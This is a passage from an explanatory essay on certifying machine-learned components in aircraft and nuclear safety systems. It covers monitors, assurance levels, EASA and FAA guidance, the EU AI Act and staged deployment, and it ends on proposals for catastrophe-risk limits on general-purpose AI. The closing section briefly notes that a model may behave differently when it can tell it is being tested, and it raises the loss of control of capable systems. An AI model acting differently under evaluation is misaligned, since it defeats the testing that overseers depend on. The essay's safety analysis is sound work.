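| The monitor intervenes when nothing is wrong | The same, without need | Major |
| The monitor stops working without warning | No immediate effect, but the aircraft has lost its protection | Major or higher |
| The network makes an error and the monitor or backup fails | The aircraft may hit the ground | Catastrophic |

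The standards differ on how far the network's assurance level may fall. Morikawa and Matsubara, working from car and industrial standards, conclude that developers can treat the learned part as unrelated to safety if the monitor is sufficiently independent and takes over the original safety level. Under the aircraft guideline ARP4754, the network would still need level C or higher if the other function is at level A. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown that some learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, are compatible with conventional assurance up to level C. Level C is therefore a realistic grade for a well-monitored network.

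Durand and colleagues rely on this reasoning for their runway detector, noting that it does not operate the aircraft's controls directly.

If the monitor can be broken for more than one flight without anyone noticing (the third row of the table), the FAA's rules for hidden failures allow the failure it guards against only about once in 100,000 hours. A network that errs once in 10,000 one-hour flights would err ten times as often as that limit allows, if the FAA counted its mistakes as failures. Testing the monitor before every flight would avoid this problem.

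A reviewer can test the lower grade in several ways:

- Remove the monitor on paper and grade the network's errors again. The result is the grade that the monitor and backup must be built for.
- List everything the network and monitor share, including sensors, power, computers, maps and the data used to set their thresholds.
- Replace the network with a program that gives the worst possible command at the worst moment. If the aircraft is safe only when such commands are rare, the manufacturer needs evidence of how rare they are.
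- Compare the conditions in which the monitor and backup both work with those the aircraft actually meets.
- Follow the number of interventions after the aircraft enters service. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising the alarm threshold just to reduce them can hide a decline in safety.

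## Deciding whether to certify: current rules and competing positions

A monitor may justify a lower grade for a learned component, but regulators decide which grades they will accept. On large airliners, European guidance currently allows learned components only up to assurance level C, so they may serve only functions whose failure would be major or less severe, not hazardous or catastrophic.

### European guidance for aircraft

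The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, set out what it expects of machine-learned components in Issue 02 of a concept paper, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance and not law, so EASA applies it to early projects through special conditions.

EASA initially rejects any component that needs level A or B if its network is trained on labelled examples, such as images with the runway marked. If the training data have no labels, EASA accepts only level D, the level for minor failures. It explains that it has little experience of such components in service, and that nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of its objectives at the highest levels.

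For a trained neural network, applicants replace much of the usual tracing from requirements to code with "learning assurance". They define the operating domain, show that the data represent it, and measure the network's performance on separate data. They must also show that the network performs no worse after it is converted to run on the aircraft's computer.

EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how well the network generalises to new inputs. For image networks, such bounds are still far too loose to be useful. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive tests. Because the bounds are so loose for image networks, the tests will have to provide nearly all the evidence.

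EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have, separately from severity. A Level 1 system helps a person decide or act. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions, but a person supervises and can override it. A Level 3 system decides on its own, with a person supervising remotely or no supervision at all. Even a system at a low level can cause harm, because a pilot may follow bad advice.

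EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general requirements for systems at Levels 1 and 2. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

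### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published a roadmap for the safety of AI in 2024. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, contrast it with EASA's approach. EASA writes general guidance before it approves applications, whereas the FAA works through individual applications and expects broader standards to follow.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Its first approvals will cover only fixed models. It wants to begin with low-criticality functions and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

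Collins Aerospace has taken one neural network through this process. The network recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and method, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

Collins chose a level D function because an error in it would do little harm. The network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could compare the outputs of the two. A camera system that detects runways has no such reference, so this agreement is weak evidence of how the FAA would judge one.

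Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named a runway-overrun warning as the likely first application, followed by a system that detects other aircraft. In September 2026, EASA described its recent work to Asian and Pacific regulators and listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved system (EASA, 2026).

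### The joint standard is still a draft

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been writing a shared standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, since 2019. It would give manufacturers one accepted method to present to both regulators.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft by SAE International and EUROCAE, gives June 2026 as the target publication date. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

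The draft standard covers only networks that developers train on labelled data and then freeze. Manufacturers must still carry out a functional hazard analysis, and they may not use the standard if the analysis requires a level stricter than C.

| | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | FAA roadmap | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level for a learned component in an aircraft | C, or D if the training data have no labels | No fixed limit, but starts with functions such as level D | C |
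| Learning in service | Excluded | Excluded from first approvals | Excluded |

The draft and EASA's guidance differ on air traffic control equipment, which has its own scale of software levels, with 1 the strictest. The draft goes up to level 2, but EASA accepts systems only up to level 3. Unless one of the two changes, a supplier could follow the finished standard and still have its system rejected.

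SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed network as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, and they define it as safe if its performance meets a threshold. A network can therefore count as correct and still make errors, if they are few enough. The manufacturer has to design the rest of the aircraft to tolerate those errors, which requires knowing how they cluster as well as how many there are.

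### General industry and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, the main international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It extends the thinking behind IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can use existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify other methods that provide the necessary assurance.
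- **Class III:** no known set of methods is enough.

It also considers what the AI does. Software that decides when to stop a machine needs more assurance than software that only helps engineers design the machine. AI can also affect a safety function without being part of it. For example, a learned controller might let a chemical tank overfill more often, so the conventional cut-off has to act more often.

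TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. ISO and IEC have planned TS 22440 as its successor, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. TS 22440 should give companies definite requirements to meet, but a requirement to use a suitable method does not help much if a component is in Class III.

The EU's AI Act is a law and applies to many industries. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that must undergo outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It also covers safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must:

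- manage risks throughout the system's life;
- use suitable data;
- document the system and have it keep automatic logs;
- tell users how it works and where its limits are;
- make human oversight possible;
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products.

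Aircraft makers will meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems through aviation law rather than directly under the Act. Article 108 requires the EU to take those requirements into account in future aviation rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response.

The Act sets no permitted failure rate. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, which might mean 99% for a maintenance tool and far more for a flight control, so engineers still need an FHA to define it. The Act's record-keeping requirements are more useful, because investigators can use logs to find out what a network received and what it did.

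### What reactor regulators have said

In September 2024, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to build on existing safety engineering and to base the amount of scrutiny on how much autonomy the AI has and what would happen if it failed. They also ask developers to plan for people's roles and for the system's whole life. They do not set a failure rate for learned components.

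ONR has since published a research report by the consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Such research can inform ONR's inspectors, but a British applicant must still satisfy the same safety principles that apply to any other equipment.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) describes four levels of AI use, from a program that gives people information to one that operates without human intervention. The NRC expects to review the more autonomous uses more closely. The plan prepares the agency to review AI but doesn't approve any particular use of it. A company that wanted to use a protection system based on machine learning would still have to meet the NRC's rules on independence and common-cause failure, which are already difficult to meet with conventional software.

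### AI in nuclear plants today

Most AI in American nuclear plants handles documents. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search technical records. Other plants use machine learning to sort reports of equipment problems. These tools can cause harm if a technician relies on a wrong answer, but they cannot open a valve or move a control rod.

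EASA has suggested a sensible rule for tools of this kind in aviation. A tool may not need approval if someone independently checks all of its output, but it needs assurance in proportion to the risk if people rely on its output in safety work without that check. Under this rule, a search tool that shows the original page needs less scrutiny than one that writes its own summary.

Researchers at Purdue University in Indiana have trained models on data from the university's small PUR-1 reactor to predict its signals and detect anomalies. In 2019, PUR-1 became the first reactor in the United States with a fully digital control system.

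Reports about "autonomous" reactors often confuse three things. A conventional automatic controller moves a control rod by a fixed rule, for example to hold power at a set level, and reactors have used such controllers for decades. A prediction model estimates what the reactor will do but controls nothing. A learned controller moves the rod based on what it learned in training, and only this third type raises the full certification problem.

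PUR-1 produces about 10 kilowatts of heat, and a large power reactor produces some 300,000 times as much. Just after shutdown, PUR-1's decay heat is less than the heat an electric kettle produces. An experiment there can therefore show how a model handles real signals, but it reveals little about the risk of losing cooling.

### The National Academies' findings

In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee found that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems. The committee's main reasons are that training aims for a low average error, which favours common cases over rare ones, and that nobody can guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

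The committee recommends an approach similar to FHA, which starts by dividing the operating domain into scenarios. For a self-driving car, one scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Engineers then set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where an error would do more harm, and collect enough data to meet each target. A separate team collects the test data.

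Learned components should also report how uncertain they are, so that the rest of the system can act cautiously. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down until it can. The reported uncertainty must be accurate, so answers given with 99% confidence should be right 99% of the time. Engineers can check that with a few thousand examples, but checking an error rate of one in a billion is subject to the same limit as ordinary testing.

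Systems that work in the open world will meet things nobody anticipated. The committee wants them to detect such novelties, and wants developers to collect new data and retrain the network. However, engineers cannot test a novelty detector properly before deployment, because they can only test it on novelties they have thought of. The detector that decides whether a car is inside its operating domain has a similar problem if it uses learned vision that makes its own errors.

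Retraining is awkward under rules that allow only frozen networks. Developers can comply by retraining on the ground and submitting each new version for approval. But if a network needs a new version every month, engineers will never accumulate years of evidence about any one version. A rule that allowed learning in flight would be worse, because the aircraft could behave in ways nobody had tested.

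### Keeping learned components out of catastrophic functions

The simplest position is to keep the current rules. Engineers cannot show by testing that a neural network makes a catastrophic error less than once in a billion hours, and no proof covers everything a camera may see. Conventional systems already work very well for most functions whose failure would be catastrophic, so airlines give up little by waiting.

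This argument is strong for flight controls and reactor trips. It is weaker for tasks that no conventional system can do, such as recognising an unexpected vehicle on a runway, because the alternative is to rely on people, who also make mistakes.

The rule also depends on a correct FHA. Boeing graded unwanted activation of MCAS, a function whose failure destroyed two aircraft, as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. Under EASA's guidance, the hazardous grade would have ruled out a machine-learned version of MCAS. If Boeing had given only the major grade, a machine-learned version would have been eligible.

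A limit on assurance levels also gives less protection on small aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) accepts level C for some catastrophic failures in light single-engine aircraft. On those aircraft, a rule that allows learned components "up to level C" could allow them in a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Regulators could prevent this by also setting a limit based on failure severity.

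### Admitting them behind conventional protection

Many engineers would accept a learned component in a dangerous function if a conventional monitor and backup could contain its errors. The technical obstacle is finding a monitor that does not fail on the same inputs as the network.

EASA also says in its guidance that manufacturers should not reduce the assurance level of items within the part of the system that contains the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a learned component gets no credit for being a small part of a larger system. On a narrower reading, the manufacturer could still give the network level C and the monitor level A when it first divides the function between them. The broader reading would rule out a learned landing system however good its monitor was, so EASA should state explicitly which reading it intends.

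In a reactor, the obvious place for a learned component is the system that adjusts power in normal operation, with the conventional trip as backup. The IAEA's scheme puts such a control system in its lowest safety category. But the plant would need to trip more often with a poor controller. If it needed three trips a year instead of one, failed shutdowns would be three times as frequent, even with the same trip system.

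This position still offers the most promising way to use learned components in dangerous systems today, provided the regulator limits how often the protection has to act and checks that rate in service.

### Accepting weaker proof for a safety benefit

Regulators normally ask what happens when a system fails and give no credit for accidents it prevents. This can keep useful equipment out of aircraft. In Proposed Issue 03, EASA suggests counting a "net safety benefit". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, a manufacturer that demonstrated such a benefit could lower the required assurance level by one step. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures, and a special board would judge each case.

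The argument works best for warnings. Suppose crews overrun a runway once in 2 million landings, and a learned system warns them in time to prevent half of these accidents. The crews it fails to warn are no worse off than before. The manufacturer needs good evidence that the system catches about half of the dangerous landings, and a few hundred realistic trials can provide it. The manufacturer also needs to show that false alarms are rare enough.

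People may change their behaviour, though. If pilots came to rely on the warning and let twice as many landings go wrong, and the warning caught half of them, the number of overruns would not change.

The argument is much weaker for a system that controls the aircraft. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system causes fatal accidents no more often than the airlines' overall rate for 2024, about one in 13 million flight hours, would take 39 million flight hours without a fatal accident, or about five months of the world's airline flying. But a system that only just met this standard could double the number of fatal accidents, because the existing causes would remain. The system has to be compared with only the accidents it would replace. There are far fewer of those, so showing that it causes no more than that would take far longer.

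An average also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Every copy of a network may make the same mistake on the same evening when faced with an unusual sunset, whereas two pilots may make different mistakes or none. A regulator that accepts "better than people" as a standard should therefore also limit how many aircraft one shared error could affect.

### Building confidence in stages

The FAA's approach depends on gaining experience where errors do little harm. In "shadow operations", which EASA's proposal also provides for, a network runs during real flights but controls nothing, so engineers can compare its output with what the crew or a conventional system did.

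Some field experience is unavoidable if the National Academies committee is right that developers cannot check certain assumptions before deployment. The table shows how much that experience can help in certifying a component, assuming 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year with no failures.

| To support the limit for | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
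| Minor failures | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major failures | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous failures | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic failures | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Staged use can therefore take a component from minor to major functions within a reasonable time. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft could reach the hazardous limit in two years but would need 200 years to reach the catastrophic limit. Every significant retraining restarts the count unless the manufacturer can show that the old evidence still applies.

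A regulator could instead let a fleet grow slowly. Under Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for a million hours without failure should give it about a 99% chance of running another 10,000 without failure. This supports growing the fleet in small steps, but a 1% chance of disaster at each step is far too high for an airliner. The method therefore suits functions whose failure would be damaging but not catastrophic.

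Experience also has to come from conditions like those in which the system will be used. Cargo flights in clear weather provide little evidence about passenger flights in snow. Managers who have invested in one stage will want to move on to the next, so the regulator should set the criteria for doing so in advance, including the results that would stop the programme.

### Changing the targets

The remaining option is to relax the target, as the FAA has done for small aeroplanes. Its guidance for light single-engine aircraft allows a catastrophic failure condition once in a million hours, a thousand times as often as on a large airliner. The FAA derived the figure much as the British did for Concorde. It started from about one accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, attributed 10% of the accidents to aircraft systems, and divided the result among an assumed ten failure conditions.

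The FAA also reasoned that stricter requirements would keep modern instruments out of light aircraft, where pilot error causes most accidents. This reasoning is a good precedent for relaxing a target when the rule prevents an improvement. But light aircraft carry few people, and their accident rate was much higher to begin with.

For airliners, the same reasoning would make the target stricter, because flying has become safer since the 1960s. Making the limit ten times looser would not solve the testing problem, because it would still require 300 million failure-free hours. To reduce that to 300,000 hours, the regulator would have to allow a catastrophic failure once in 100,000 hours. The world's airlines fly about 90 million hours a year, so at that rate one such failure condition could cause 900 crashes a year.

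Regulators could reasonably express the targets for learned components as limits per landing or per encounter with another aircraft, instead of as an average per hour. Such limits would better match the way networks fail and would improve the evidence without making the aircraft less safe.

### A reactor-style limit for general-purpose AI

Some researchers want to extend numerical safety targets from reactors to general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that companies should have to show that the risk of catastrophe is below an agreed limit before they release a powerful system. He has suggested a limit on the order of one in 100 million per year for human extinction.

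In 2025, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly proposed that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a very capable system. He follows the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered before the first atomic test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million.

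The proposal puts the burden of proof on the company that creates the risk, as aviation and nuclear rules do. It also requires people to state how much risk they would accept. No industry described here would license work that its developer privately believes has a 10% chance of ending in disaster.

The main objection is that nobody has an accepted way to calculate the number. Reactor analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and work through the protections against each one. They have failure records for many of the parts. A general-purpose model has no complete list of functions, and the ways it could contribute to a catastrophe depend on what people ask it to do and which tools they connect to it. It may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Expert estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to more than 10%, which suggests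 they reflect each expert's assumptions more than any shared evidence.

Testing cannot show that the probability of a catastrophe is below one in 100 million per year, because supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take 300 million years without a catastrophe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, proposes a way to produce such a number. Developers would build a mathematical model of the world, specify which outcomes are unacceptable, and have a verifier prove an upper limit on how likely the AI is to cause them. The approach resembles the proofs about collision-avoidance networks and could work for a narrow task with well-understood physics. For a system that advises millions of people, the model would have to predict how they respond, and a proof based on a wrong model could give false confidence.

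Nuclear history partly answers the objection. American power reactors had run for almost two decades before the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 estimated the frequency of core melts. Until then, regulators relied on physical barriers, backup systems and a requirement that every plant be able to survive a set of assumed accidents. AI regulators could likewise require independent protections and outside review even before anyone can calculate the overall risk. They could also specify outcomes that developers must make practically impossible.

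If regulators demanded the number now, no company could honestly supply it, so the rule would effectively ban the systems it covered. Russell thinks that is the right result for a technology whose makers cannot show that it is safe. His critics reply that a ban should be debated openly, with its drawbacks considered, rather than result from a calculation that nobody knows how to do.
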